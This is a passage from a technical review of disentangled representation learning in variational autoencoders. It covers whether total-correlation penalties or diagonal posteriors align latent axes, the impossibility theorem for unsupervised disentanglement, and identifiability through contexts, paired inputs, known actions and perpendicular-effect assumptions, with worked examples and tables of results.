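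On images, bfVAE had the highest LSSI of the six methods, but its scores were low, at 0.184 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 0.116 on CelebA. Low scores could mean that the dimensions are poorly separated or that the true factors overlap in the pixels, and the index cannot distinguish between the two.

The same simulated tables provide a small, recent test of the TC penalty. Over ten runs on the smaller table, FactorVAE's mean FactorVAE score was 0.90 (standard deviation 0.06), and a plain VAE's was 0.84 (0.07). On the larger table, the plain VAE already scored 0.99, so the penalty could hardly improve the result.

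### Robot photographs and monkey neurons

Muhammad Waleed Gondal and colleagues introduced MPI3D in 2019 to test whether results on rendered images hold for photographs. It contains over a million photographs of objects on a robot arm and two simulated versions of the same scenes. The seven factors include the object's colour, shape and size and the position of the arm. Models trained on the simulated images transferred poorly to the photographs, but the simulated images were useful for choosing methods and settings. This is more encouraging than the 59.3% in the other 2019 study, probably because the simulated and real scenes share the same factors, as dSprites and its coloured variant do.

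Locatello and colleagues added MPI3D to the longer 2020 version of their study, which covered more than 14,000 models, and again found no reliable way to identify good models without labels. In the α-TCVAE and λβ-VAE experiments described earlier, scores on the photographs also depended on the method and the penalty.

There is no agreed list of factors for faces, so Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) used the brain as a reference in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*. They recorded how single neurons in a face-selective area of the macaque brain responded to photographs of faces, then compared the responses with the latent dimensions of β-VAEs trained on faces. Single dimensions matched single neurons more closely than the units of several other models did, including deep classifiers and a hand-built model of face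 appearance. The β-VAE's decoder could reconstruct new faces from the signals of a handful of neurons.

A match between single units is more informative than one between whole codes, because rotating a code preserves its information but changes what each dimension represents. The result suggests that the dimensions β-VAE learns from faces are not arbitrary, but it does not establish that they are the true factors behind the images, since the neurons might encode a different but equally useful description. It also does not test a separate TC penalty, because β-VAE penalises the whole KL term.

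### How far one can rely on a trained model today

The more recent comparisons by Meo and colleagues, by Vu and colleagues and in the 2025 causal-intervention study used only three to ten seeds. If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.06, as in the earlier example, the difference between two methods' averages has a standard error of 0.049 with three seeds each, 0.027 with ten and 0.012 with 50. Kim and Mnih's gap of 0.09 with ten seeds is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but a gap of 0.05 with three seeds could easily be.

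Training several runs and choosing well among them can help more than these averages suggest. With the same spread, the best of ten runs would score about 0.09 above the average run, as much as Kim and Mnih gained by replacing β-VAE with FactorVAE, but identifying the best run requires labels. Choosing by a label-free ranking with a correlation of 0.6 would improve on the average run by only about 0.055, and only if the correlation holds among runs that differ solely in their seed.

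## Is it the penalty or the encoder's design that separates the factors?

Chen and colleagues attribute β-VAE's success to the total correlation (TC) part of its KL term. A rival explanation is the diagonal posterior, in which the encoder adds noise to each latent dimension separately. β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE all penalise TC and normally have diagonal posteriors, so comparing them cannot show which feature matters.

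The ablations by Chen and colleagues also do not show whether a TC penalty would separate the factors without a diagonal posterior, because they only compare the parts of the KL term with one another. One ablation removed the penalty on information, and another replaced the fixed Gaussian prior with a learned one that could take other shapes but still had independent dimensions. Neither change made a significant difference, and they concluded that the weight on TC is the most useful one to tune.

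### Why β-VAE needs something else to fix its axes

*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) starts from the fact that all of a trained VAE's codes can be rotated by the same angle without changing the training objective, provided that the encoder can produce the rotated posteriors. If the decoder undoes the rotation before it draws the image, the reconstructions stay the same. The KL term also stays the same, because the standard Gaussian prior is equally dense in every direction. But disentanglement depends on the angle, because a rotated code mixes the factors.

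TC usually changes under rotation, which might seem to contradict this. But in β-VAE the mismatch part of the KL term changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Suppose two latent dimensions hold a shape's horizontal and vertical positions, each uniformly distributed with unit variance. The codes then fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes the dimensions dependent, but it also makes each one look more like a Gaussian. Ignoring the encoder's noise, the penalties in nats are:

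| Code | TC | Mismatch | β-VAE penalty, β = 4 | β-TCVAE penalty, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the positions | 0 | 0.35 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 0.31 | 0.05 | 1.41 | 1.27 |

The table omits the information part because it is the same in both rows. β-VAE gives TC and mismatch equal weight, so it does not favour the aligned code, and the TC inside its KL term cannot explain why its axes line up. β-TCVAE and FactorVAE give TC more weight than mismatch, so they do favour the aligned code. This preference disappears if the codes already follow a standard Gaussian distribution, because TC is then zero at every angle.

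### How diagonal noise selects the axes

The diagonal posterior favors some rotations of the code over others because it cannot represent covariance between dimensions. If the noise forms a narrow ellipse along one axis, rotating the code tilts the ellipse, and a tilted ellipse has nonzero covariance.

The effect is easiest to follow in a linear VAE with two latent dimensions. Its decoder multiplies the code by a matrix whose columns, $c_1$ and $c_2$, give the change in the output when each dimension increases by one. The argument of Rolínek and colleagues then runs as follows:

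1. The encoder adds noise with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, and the decoder turns it into an average squared output error of $\sigma_1^2\lVert c_1\rVert^2 + \sigma_2^2\lVert c_2\rVert^2$. There is no cross term because the two noises are independent.
2. Less noise means a larger KL term, which contains $-\ln\sigma_j^2$ for each dimension. Training can therefore afford only a limited amount of precision. Fix that amount by requiring $\sigma_1\sigma_2 = 1$.
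3. The error is smallest when the dimension with the longer column gets less noise. With the best split it equals $2\lVert c_1\rVert\lVert c_2\rVert$.
4. Rotating the code changes the lengths of the columns but not the area of the parallelogram they span. The product of the lengths is never less than that area, and equals it only when the columns are perpendicular.

The noise therefore does the least damage when the two dimensions change the output in perpendicular directions.

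In an example from the paper, the columns are (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), with squared lengths of 50 and 3. The smallest error for these columns is $2\sqrt{150}$, or 24.5. After a 45-degree rotation, the squared lengths are 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest error is 52.4. The original columns are not quite perpendicular, so the best rotation would lower the error to 23.2. A posterior with a full covariance matrix reaches 23.2 at every rotation, because its noise can be correlated across latent dimensions to match the columns.

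For a linear VAE, the perpendicular directions are the principal components of the data. The first principal component is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the others. Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, gives the exact solution. Let $U$ hold the principal directions, let the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ hold the variances along them, and let $s^2$ be the variance of the output noise. The best decoder matrix and the matching posterior covariance are

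$$W = U(\Lambda - s^2 I)^{1/2}R, \qquad \Sigma = s^2 R^\top \Lambda^{-1} R$$

where $R$ is any rotation. With a full covariance, every $R$ fits the data equally well. If $\Sigma$ has to be diagonal and the variances in $\Lambda$ differ, $R$ can only reorder the axes or flip their signs.

Suppose the variances are 4 and 1 and the output noise is 0.1. When the axes are aligned, the posterior variances are 0.025 and 0.1. When the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the two dimensions of the ideal posterior have a correlation of 0.6. The best diagonal approximation then makes the training objective worse by 0.22 nats per data point, while a full covariance doesn't make it worse at all. If both variances were 1, a diagonal posterior would not make the objective worse at any angle, so using one would not favor any particular axes.

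Allen trained both versions on data from a linear model. Both fitted the data, but only the version with diagonal covariance aligned its axes with the principal components. That version learned more slowly because it had to find one of a few solutions rather than any of infinitely many.

### Extending the argument to deep networks

In a deep decoder, the Jacobian takes the place of a single matrix. It records how much each output value changes when each latent dimension moves slightly from its current value. Rolínek and colleagues proved, under several simplifications, that the noise argument favours perpendicular Jacobian columns. They assumed a squared reconstruction error, held the reconstruction from the mean code fixed, and minimised the logarithm of the error that the noise causes. They also assumed that each dimension is either nearly noise-free or unused. The loss based on this last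 assumption stayed within 3% of the real KL term for at least 90% of training on all five data sets.

Allen starts from an exact condition for the best Gaussian posterior. For a decoder $d(z)$ with Gaussian output noise,

$$\Sigma_x^{-1} = I + \frac{1}{\beta s^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\Big[J_z^\top J_z - \big(x-d(z)\big)^\top H_z\Big]$$

where $J_z$ is the decoder Jacobian. The diagonal entries of $J_z^\top J_z$ are the squared lengths of the columns, and the other entries are zero when the columns are perpendicular. $H_z$ contains the decoder's second derivatives, which the formula weights by the reconstruction error $x-d(z)$. In a linear model $H_z$ is zero, and a diagonal covariance goes with perpendicular columns, as before.

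He then defines disentanglement as a property of the images a model generates. Their distribution has to split into independent one-dimensional parts, with each latent dimension controlling one part. Given a prior with independent dimensions, he proves that this happens exactly when the decoder meets two conditions almost everywhere:

- **Perpendicular effects.** Moving along one latent dimension changes the output in a direction perpendicular to the effects of all the others.
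- **Separate strengths.** The size of a dimension's effect depends only on the value of that dimension.

The conditions in Allen's theorem are stricter than the usual idea of a disentangled code, and even the true factors of dSprites, a standard set of test images, meet them only roughly. A large heart has a longer outline than a small one, so moving it one step changes more pixels, and the size of position's effect on the image therefore depends on scale. For an ellipse tilted at 45 degrees, the pixel changes from moving right and moving up are not perpendicular either.

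He acknowledges that the link between diagonal posteriors and the two conditions is also incomplete. The formula constrains an average over the posterior, not the decoder at each point, and it covers only the parts of the latent space that the posteriors reach. The off-diagonal entries of its two derivative terms could cancel each other, so he has to assume that both terms are diagonal. Even with that assumption, the condition on strengths follows only to a first approximation. He suggests that these gaps may explain why VAEs disentangle inconsistently.

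Another gap is that the formula holds for the best posterior among all Gaussians. If the encoder is restricted to diagonal posteriors, the best one has to match only the diagonal entries on the right-hand side, so the formula does not force the off-diagonal entries to be zero. The pressure on them is indirect, like the loss of 0.22 nats in the linear example, and other parts of the objective can outweigh it.

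In Allen's account, β also has a role that does not involve TC. For a Gaussian decoder, raising β has the same effect as assuming more output noise, which widens the posteriors. The pressure towards perpendicular effects then applies across more of the latent space, and neighbouring posteriors overlap more. On dSprites, lowering β from 1 to 0.001 during training gave sharp reconstructions and good disentanglement. Keeping β at 0.001 throughout also gave sharp reconstructions, but disentanglement was poor.

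### What happens without the diagonal posterior

Three groups tested the explanation by giving the encoder a less restricted posterior. Rolínek and colleagues let β-VAE use a full covariance matrix. On dSprites, its score on a variant of the mutual information gap (MIG) fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder, which has no noise or KL term. The effects of different latent variables on the decoder's output also became much less perpendicular. Their distance from perpendicular, where zero is ideal, rose from 0.76 to 1.73, compared with 1.86 for a decoder with random weights.

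Allen made the same change on dSprites, with five runs per setting. MIG broadly rose with β when the posteriors were diagonal but showed no clear trend when they had full covariance. On celebrity portraits, the diagonal version more clearly separated properties such as lighting and face direction. The two versions reconstructed the portraits about equally well, so the difference is unlikely to come from a general failure to train the full-covariance model.

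*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) went further and replaced the diagonal Gaussian posterior with a normalising flow, an invertible network that reshapes a simple distribution into a more complicated one. This allows the posterior to be tilted or curved. The rest of the network and the training procedure stayed the same. The table gives the means and spreads over ten seeds.

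| Data set and score | β-VAE | FactorVAE | β-TCVAE | β-VAE with flow posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, DCI disentanglement | 0.188 ± 0.097 | 0.253 ± 0.062 | 0.296 ± 0.091 | 0.098 ± 0.031 |
| dSprites, MIG | 0.107 ± 0.071 | 0.164 ± 0.065 | 0.178 ± 0.069 | 0.044 ± 0.019 |
| dSprites, FactorVAE score | 0.652 ± 0.102 | 0.735 ± 0.097 | 0.731 ± 0.120 | 0.602 ± 0.100 |
| 3D Shapes, DCI disentanglement | 0.535 ± 0.303 | 0.676 ± 0.085 | 0.654 ± 0.303 | 0.184 ± 0.039 |
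| 3D Shapes, MIG | 0.228 ± 0.179 | 0.298 ± 0.134 | 0.290 ± 0.241 | 0.062 ± 0.022 |
| 3D Shapes, FactorVAE score | 0.839 ± 0.101 | 0.823 ± 0.068 | 0.873 ± 0.140 | 0.714 ± 0.083 |

A flexible posterior should make it easier for the codes to match the prior, and so to become independent. Simon and colleagues argue that disentanglement should then have improved if independence were enough, but DCI disentanglement fell by about half on dSprites and by two-thirds on 3D Shapes. If the spreads are standard deviations, these drops are 2.8 and 3.6 times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

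The same table also supports the TC penalty. On dSprites, β-TCVAE's DCI score was 0.108 higher than β-VAE's, a larger difference than the 0.090 that β-VAE lost with the flow posterior. The gain is about 2.6 standard errors, and FactorVAE's smaller gain is about 1.8. On 3D Shapes, both methods had higher average DCI scores than β-VAE, but the gains are within 1.5 standard errors. The penalty may therefore still help once the posterior has fixed the axes. Rolínek and colleagues note that the diagonal posterior does not directly encourage independence, so it makes sense for newer methods to add terms that do.

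Part of the drop with the flow posterior may have other causes, because a flow changes more than the direction of the noise. Its KL term generally has no closed form, so training has to estimate it from samples. The flow posterior also has no simple mean to use as each image's code, and different substitutes could get different scores. The flow models may also have kept less information about the factors, because even the β-VAE score, which tolerates a good deal of mixing between dimensions, fell from 0.82 to 0.73 on dSprites and from 0.97 to 0.80 on 3D Shapes. Reconstruction errors would help to check this, but the published table does not include them.

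The full-covariance tests avoid most of these problems because a full Gaussian still has a mean and a closed-form KL term. Their results agree with those of the flow test, and together the experiments are stronger evidence for the role of the diagonal posterior than any one of them alone.

None of these comparisons combines an explicit TC penalty with an unrestricted posterior. FactorVAE with a full covariance would be a practical test, because its classifier needs only samples. If it scored as badly as β-VAE does with a full covariance, that would mean the penalty needs the diagonal posterior to fix the axes. If it scored well, that would mean the penalty could fix them on its own, as the rotated-square example suggests it might.

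### Normalising flows without a VAE

Simon and colleagues also argue from normalising flows trained directly on data. Such a flow converts each data point into a code with the same number of dimensions, and training makes the observed data as probable as possible under a Gaussian distribution of codes. For data with entropy $H(x)$, the average loss is

$$H(x) + \mathrm{TC}(z) + \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)$$

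The entropy does not depend on the model, so training reduces TC and mismatch, which both also appear in the VAE's KL term. Yet ordinary flows do not generally produce disentangled codes.

This argument is convincing against the idea that low TC is enough to separate the factors. A perfectly trained flow has no TC, and every rotation of its code fits equally well. The argument is weaker evidence against FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, which give TC more weight than mismatch. A flow's loss weights the two equally, so rotating the code doesn't change it, just as rotation wouldn't change β-VAE's loss without the diagonal posterior.

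To test the argument, Simon and colleagues trained several models on synthetic data generated from six independent factors. They also trained a flow with an added penalty that is zero only when the Jacobian's columns are perpendicular. This penalty is the logarithm of the ratio of the product of the column lengths to the volume the columns span, the same two quantities compared in step 4 of the linear example.

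| Model | DCI disentanglement | MIG |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flow | 0.147 ± 0.060 | 0.076 ± 0.039 |
| VAE | 0.482 ± 0.154 | 0.201 ± 0.091 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.677 ± 0.167 | 0.328 ± 0.120 |
| Flow with perpendicular columns | 0.889 ± 0.135 | 0.614 ± 0.143 |

Lost information does not explain the ordinary flow's low scores, because its DCI informativeness was 0.975, slightly above the VAE's 0.959. However, the data favored the added penalty, because Simon and colleagues generated them with a function whose Jacobian columns are perpendicular, as the penalty assumes. The result shows that the penalty works when its assumption is true. Simon and colleagues could not apply it directly to images because computing the full Jacobian at every training step would take too long.

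β-TCVAE again did better than the VAE. Simon and colleagues attribute this to a lower penalty on information, but β-TCVAE as Chen and colleagues defined it penalises information exactly as much as a plain VAE does. If the VAE in this comparison is a plain one, the only difference between the two objectives is the weight on TC, and the result is evidence that the penalty helps.

Simon and colleagues also rely on a 2022 proof by Patrik Reizinger and colleagues that diagonal posteriors lead to perpendicular effects. Allen disputes this proof, partly because one step assumes that $\big|\lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert b\rVert^2\big|$ never exceeds $\lVert a-b\rVert^2$. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the first expression is 3 and the second is 1, so this objection is correct. The experiments do not depend on the proof, but the theory behind them is less settled than Simon and colleagues suggest.

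### Small changes to the data

If the diagonal posterior selects axes by their effects on the output, changing those effects should change the axes, even if the factors stay the same. According to Allen's summary, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius showed in 2021 that disentanglement can be sensitive to perturbations of the data.

The linear VAE shows how this could happen. If two independent factors with unit variance each control a separate output value, with squared strengths of 1.05 and 1, the principal components match the factors. Adding a third output that responds weakly to both, with a squared strength of 0.1 for each, leaves the factors unchanged but turns the axes that suit a diagonal posterior by 38 degrees. Each latent dimension then mixes the two factors heavily. If the original squared strengths had been 4 and 1, the same addition would have turned the axes by only 2 degrees.

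Factors with similar strengths are therefore the most likely to be mixed together. In dSprites, horizontal and vertical movements change about the same number of pixels on average, so the diagonal posterior may do little to favor horizontal and vertical axes over slanted ones. Even when it does favor one set of axes, the effect can be very small. In the example with the third output, the rotated axes improve the objective by only about 0.004 nats per data point when the noise is low. Chance differences between training runs could easily outweigh that gain, which may be one reason results depend so much on the random seed.

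If the factors were uniformly distributed, an explicit TC penalty would pull the axes back towards them, because the 38-degree rotation would add about 0.3 nats of TC, far more than the 0.004 nats it saves. If the factors were Gaussian, the rotation would add no TC, so the penalty would not correct it.

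## Can independence alone identify the true factors?

A total correlation (TC) penalty can correct a rotated code if the factors are uniform, but not if they are Gaussian. The general question is whether the factors are identifiable, meaning that the data and a set of stated assumptions leave only one possible description of them. Descriptions that differ only in the order of the factors or the scale used for each one count as the same, so a code that records a shape's area is as good as one that records its width.

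Two factors are enough to see how far an assumption of independence goes.

### Three ways to mix two factors

**Rotating a square.** In the previous section, rotating a square of uniform factors by 45 degrees raised TC from 0 to 0.31 nats. The joint entropy does not change, because the area stays the same. But each dimension becomes a weighted sum of two uniform variables, which has a higher entropy than either variable alone. For an angle θ of up to 45 degrees, the result is

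$$\mathrm{TC}(\theta) = \tan\theta + 2\ln\cos\theta$$

The total correlation is 0.15 nats at a rotation of 10 degrees and exactly 1 − ln 2 (about 0.31) nats at 45 degrees. At 45 degrees the square stands on one corner, and the two dimensions are visibly dependent, since when one is at its maximum, the other must be at the middle of its range.

The joint distribution of two independent standard Gaussian factors is circularly symmetric, so rotating the axes by any angle leaves TC at zero, even when each new dimension is an equal mixture of the two factors.

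**Twisting a Gaussian cloud.** The angle of rotation can vary with distance from the centre. Suppose every point turns by 45 degrees for each unit of distance. The points on a thin ring around the centre turn together, and they were already spread evenly, so the ring still looks the same. The cloud is therefore still a standard Gaussian, and TC is still zero.

The code now mixes the factors nonlinearly. With the second factor held at 0, raising the first from 1 to 2 and then to 3 moves the code from (0.71, 0.71) to (0, 2) and then to (−2.12, 2.12). Both dimensions of the code change, and the first dimension falls as the first factor rises.

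The same twist can also go undetected when the factors are uniform. One converts each factor to a standard Gaussian by matching percentiles, twists the cloud of points around the origin, and converts each dimension back. Suppose the factors are a shape's horizontal and vertical positions, each between 0 and 1. The position (0.84, 0.5) becomes (1, 0) on the Gaussian scale, (0.71, 0.71) after the twist, and (0.76, 0.76) after the return to percentiles. Over the whole data set, the new code fills the square as evenly as the old one. A TC penalty can thus detect a rotation applied directly to the uniform factors, but not this rearrangement.

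### Linear and nonlinear mixtures

Researchers studied this problem in independent component analysis (ICA) long before VAEs. In the linear version, each observed value is a weighted sum of unknown independent sources, as when several microphones record several people talking. Rescaling the data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance leaves only a rotation to find, and the correct rotation minimises TC.

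Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that independence identifies the sources of a linear mixture, up to order and scale, if at most one of them is Gaussian. Two independent Gaussian sources scaled to equal variance stay independent under any rotation, so independence can't determine the original axes. A single Gaussian source can be identified because rotating it into a non-Gaussian source makes the resulting dimensions dependent.

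The guarantee no longer holds when the mixture can be nonlinear. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that the problem then has infinitely many solutions. The Darmois construction, for example, turns almost any continuous data into a code with independent dimensions. For two observed values, the first dimension is the percentile of the first value. The second dimension is the percentile of the second value among data points that share the same first value. That percentile is uniformly distributed whatever the first value is, so the two dimensions are independent.

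If two standardized Gaussian measurements have a correlation of 0.8, a data point at (1, 1) is at the 84th percentile of the first measurement. Among points with the same first measurement, the second has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so the value 1 is at the 63rd percentile. Starting with the second measurement instead swaps the two percentiles. The two orders give different codes, each with perfectly independent components, and the data can't show which is right. A flexible enough encoder can reach zero TC without finding any real factors.

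### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues turned this ambiguity into a theorem about disentanglement. Take any two or more independent factors with a continuous joint distribution. The theorem states that there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ with two properties:

- $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, so its dimensions are also independent.
- Almost everywhere, every dimension of $f(z)$ changes when any single factor changes.

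The proof uses the percentile trick from the uniform example. Let $G$ convert each factor separately to a standard Gaussian, and let $A$ be a rotation or reflection matrix with no zero entries. Then

$$f(z) = G^{-1}\big(A\,G(z)\big)$$

$G$ and $G^{-1}$ act on one dimension at a time, so they only stretch or squeeze the axes. All the mixing comes from $A$, which leaves the Gaussian cloud unchanged. The slope of dimension $i$ with respect to factor $j$ is the entry $A_{ij}$ multiplied by positive numbers, so it is never zero. For two factors, one suitable matrix from the proof's recipe is

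$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose one program draws images from the factors $z$, and a second starts from $f(z)$, undoes $f$, and then draws the same images. Their data are identical, however many images one collects. A method trained only on the images therefore returns the same code in both cases, and if that code matches the factors of one program, it completely mixes those of the other.

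No TC objective can distinguish the two codes by itself. If the encoder can produce posteriors of any shape and the decoder can undo $f$, the reconstruction, information, TC and mismatch terms are the same for both codes. Real VAEs do prefer one code over the other, partly because their diagonal posteriors favour dimensions with perpendicular effects on the output.

The theorem shows that no unsupervised method can succeed for every possible generative model. This is narrower than the common summary that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, because it leaves open whether a given method can succeed on dSprites or on photographs of faces. Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that a method can exploit. They conclude that success needs suitable biases in both the model, so that training favors some solutions over others, and the data, so that the favored solutions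 are the true ones. The theorem covers only independent factors, though they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

They also acknowledge that the result would not surprise anyone familiar with ICA. Their addition is an alternative code in which every dimension depends on every factor.

### Information from contexts and pairs

Most ways around the theorem use information that a single unlabelled collection of images lacks. The identifiable VAE (iVAE), which Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses an extra observed variable, such as time, place or a class label. It assumes that the factors are independent given this variable and that their distributions vary with its value.

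Suppose a camera records two independent Gaussian factors by day and by night. By day both have variance 1, so a code rotated by 45 degrees has independent dimensions, just as the true code does. At night the first factor's variance rises to 4 while the second's stays at 1. The dimensions of the rotated code now have a correlation of 0.6, which gives a TC of 0.22 nats, while the true code's TC is still zero. The model uses the day/night label only to group the images, and the label does not name either factor.

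This works because the two variances change by different amounts. If both rose to 4, the night cloud would be round too and the rotation would still be undetectable. The iVAE theorem requires enough contexts to rule out all nonlinear mixtures as well as rotations. For $d$ Gaussian factors whose means and variances both depend on the context, that means $2d+1$ contexts (five for two factors) that differ in sufficiently varied ways.

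Pairs of inputs that share some factors can also help identify them. In a video, for example, an object may move between two frames while its shape and colour stay the same. A second group led by Francesco Locatello showed in 2020 that such pairs can identify the factors even if nobody says which ones changed. Their method compares the posteriors for the two images, treats the dimensions that differ least as shared, and replaces both posteriors in those dimensions with their average.

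With these pairs, we can detect the twisted code from the earlier example. Two images with factors (1, 0) and (1, 1) differ only in the second factor, but their codes are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.45, 1.34). Both dimensions of the code change, whereas only one would change in the true code.

Learning from pairs relies on the assumption that some factors stay fixed within each pair, and that the set of fixed factors varies enough between pairs to separate each factor from the rest. If horizontal and vertical position always change or stay fixed together, a model can use the pairs to separate position from colour, but not horizontal position from vertical.

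### Known actions on a system

Scientists often know what they did to produce each observation. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (Muñoz-Gil, Nautrup and colleagues, 2026) studies systems whose properties stay fixed while an experimenter acts on them in different ways. In the simplest example, one experiment measures an object's weight, $mg$, another measures the force on it in an electric field, $qE$, and a third does both. The unknown factors are the mass $m$ and the charge $q$.

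They look for a minimal code, in which each experiment uses only as many dimensions as its outcome requires. The code $(m, q)$ is minimal, but $(m, m+q)$ is not, because predicting the electric force would take both dimensions even though the force is a single number.

Their theorem compares any two minimal codes for the same experiments. If a group consists of exactly the dimensions shared by several experiments, it carries the same information in both codes, and no other dimension affects it. When the group contains a single dimension, that factor is identified. In the example, the weighing and combined experiments share only mass, and the electric and combined experiments share only charge, so both factors are identified. Without the separate electric experiment, only mass is guaranteed to be identified, because $(m, m+q)$ becomes a valid minimal code.

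The theorem assumes that outcomes are deterministic, that each outcome determines the values of the dimensions it depends on, and that no dimension is a function of the others. It does not assume independence. Some sets of experiments have no minimal code. For example, if three experiments measure $m$, $q/m$ and $q$, each needs its own dimension, but $q$ is the product of the other two, so the third assumption fails.

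Muñoz-Gil and colleagues also built VAIR, a VAE based on this principle. One encoder takes the observation and sets the mean of each latent dimension. Another takes only the action and sets the amount of noise in each dimension. The KL term favors noise, so training fills a dimension with noise whenever that dimension isn't needed to predict the outcome of the current action. The decoder predicts the outcome from the sampled code and the action.

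The main test of VAIR had four factors and two actions. The first action's outcome depended on factors 1 and 2, and the second's on factors 2, 3 and 4, so the theorem covers only factor 2. VAIR used four of its six latent dimensions. One of these was active for both actions, and it followed only factor 2.

The experiment compared VAIR with four other VAEs, including two with a TC penalty, over 20 runs each. One TC baseline only reconstructed the observations, without access to the actions, and did not fully separate the factors. The other received the action in both its encoder and its decoder, which makes it the fairer comparison. Its mutual information gap (MIG) for factor 2 was better than the first baseline's but well below VAIR's, which was close to perfect.

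VAIR has no guarantee for the other three factors, and its MIG dropped sharply on them. The TC baseline with actions, scored separately for each action, did better than VAIR on these factors on average. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues therefore suggest combining VAIR with a TC penalty.

They also point out that such a penalty could do harm. In a simulation with a collision and an electric field, VAIR learned $m$ and $q/m$ instead of $m$ and $q$, because the path of a charged object in the field depends only on the ratio. Mass and this ratio are dependent when mass and charge are independent, so a TC penalty would push the model away from the code that best describes these experiments. For example, if the logarithms of $m$ and $q$ are independent Gaussians with equal variance, the code $(m, q/m)$ has a TC of 0.35 nats.

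In the simulation, separating mass from charge also depended on controlling the actions. When Muñoz-Gil and colleagues added a strong magnetic field that affected both outcomes, each outcome depended on both mass and charge, and both latent dimensions then mixed the two properties.

### Perpendicular effects instead of labels

Simon and colleagues propose assumptions that need no contexts, pairs or actions. They require the factors to have perpendicular effects on the output at every point. They then add one of two conditions on how the factors vary across the data set:

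- **Independence.** The factors are independent, and at most one is Gaussian.
- **Full range.** Each factor has a limited range, and every combination of values can occur, though some may be much rarer than others.

Either condition is enough to identify the factors, subject to some technical requirements. The full-range condition allows factors to be correlated, so this theory does not require independence.

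The earlier examples show why the theory needs a condition of each kind. Suppose the two factors are themselves the two output values, so that their effects are perpendicular:

| Code | Independent | Perpendicular effects |
|---|---|---|
| True factors | Yes | Yes |
| Uniform factors rotated by 45 degrees | No | Yes |
| Gaussian factors twisted | Yes | No |
| Uniform factors twisted through Gaussians | Yes | No |
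| Gaussian factors rotated by 45 degrees | Yes | Yes |

From the point (1, 0), moving along the two dimensions of the twisted Gaussian code changes the output in directions 128 degrees apart, 38 degrees from perpendicular. The rotated square keeps its right angles but violates both independence and the full-range condition, because the extremes of its two dimensions never occur together. Only the rotated Gaussian code passes both tests, which is why the theorem allows at most one Gaussian factor.

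The proof for the full-range condition is mainly geometric:

1. Suppose two codes both satisfy the assumptions and describe the same data. Rescale every dimension so that the values of each code fill a cube. A smooth, invertible map then takes one cube to the other.
2. Such a map sends faces to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners.
3. Along an edge, only one dimension changes. Because the map sends that edge to another edge, only one dimension of the other code changes too. The axes of the two codes therefore match along every edge.
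4. All the edge directions meet at a corner. Simon and colleagues assume that the functions are analytic, which means that their derivatives at one point determine them everywhere. If the axes match to every order at the corner, they match throughout the cube.

The fourth step needs more than analyticity. Axes that match along the edges of the cube could still turn relative to each other inside it, for example by an angle proportional to the product of two factors. Simon and colleagues exclude this by adding the condition that if varying each factor alone does not turn the axes, varying several together does not either. They argue that any such joint effect would be a mechanism belonging to no single factor. But the condition limits how two acceptable models may differ, which is close to what the theorem is meant to prove.

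The output must also stay finite and well behaved as each factor reaches the end of its range. Without this requirement, the non-Gaussian condition does not exclude the following case. Suppose two independent factors are uniform between 0 and 1, and each output is the Gaussian value at the percentile given by one factor. Neither factor is Gaussian and their effects are perpendicular, yet the outputs form a round Gaussian cloud that looks the same after any rotation. The requirement is plausible for images because pixel values are always finite, but it is an additional assumption about the data.

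### The 720 flows

To test the theory, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalising flows. They generated data from three, six or nine factors, which were either independent or strongly dependent. In the dependent case, they typically drew a quarter of the points uniformly to guarantee a full range of combinations. For all the functions that turned factors into data, changing different factors moved the data in perpendicular directions. One family of functions preserved every angle, and a more general one preserved only the right angles between the factors' effects.

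Half of the flows had a penalty for non-perpendicular effects. With 30 runs for each combination, this makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 30 = 720 models. The main score pairs each factor with its own latent dimension and averages the strength of their correlations, so 1 is perfect.

All the flows fitted the data about equally well, but those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors. Those with it did much better and often came close to perfect recovery, whether the factors were independent or not. For the six-factor comparison in the previous section, the average scores on this measure were:

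| Model | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Flow without penalty | 0.71 ± 0.05 |
| VAE | 0.82 ± 0.09 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.89 ± 0.08 |
| Flow with penalty | 0.96 ± 0.05 |

A score of 0.71 is poorer than it sounds, because rotating two independent factors by 45 degrees also gives correlations of 0.71.

The comparison among the flow models is strong evidence for the theory in the cases it covers. Both sets of models fitted the same data and differed mainly in the penalty, so the penalty must explain the better recovery. The similar results for dependent factors also support the claim that independence is not essential.

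Recovery was worse with nine factors. Simon and colleagues attribute most failures to training, during which a flow sometimes folds the code over on itself and stays folded. To prevent this, they added another loss that keeps points near the edge of the data within the expected range, which requires some knowledge of that range. They say training can succeed without this loss but fails more often. The factors were designed to have perpendicular effects, so the experiments do not show how often real factors have such effects.

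### Has the impossibility theorem fallen?

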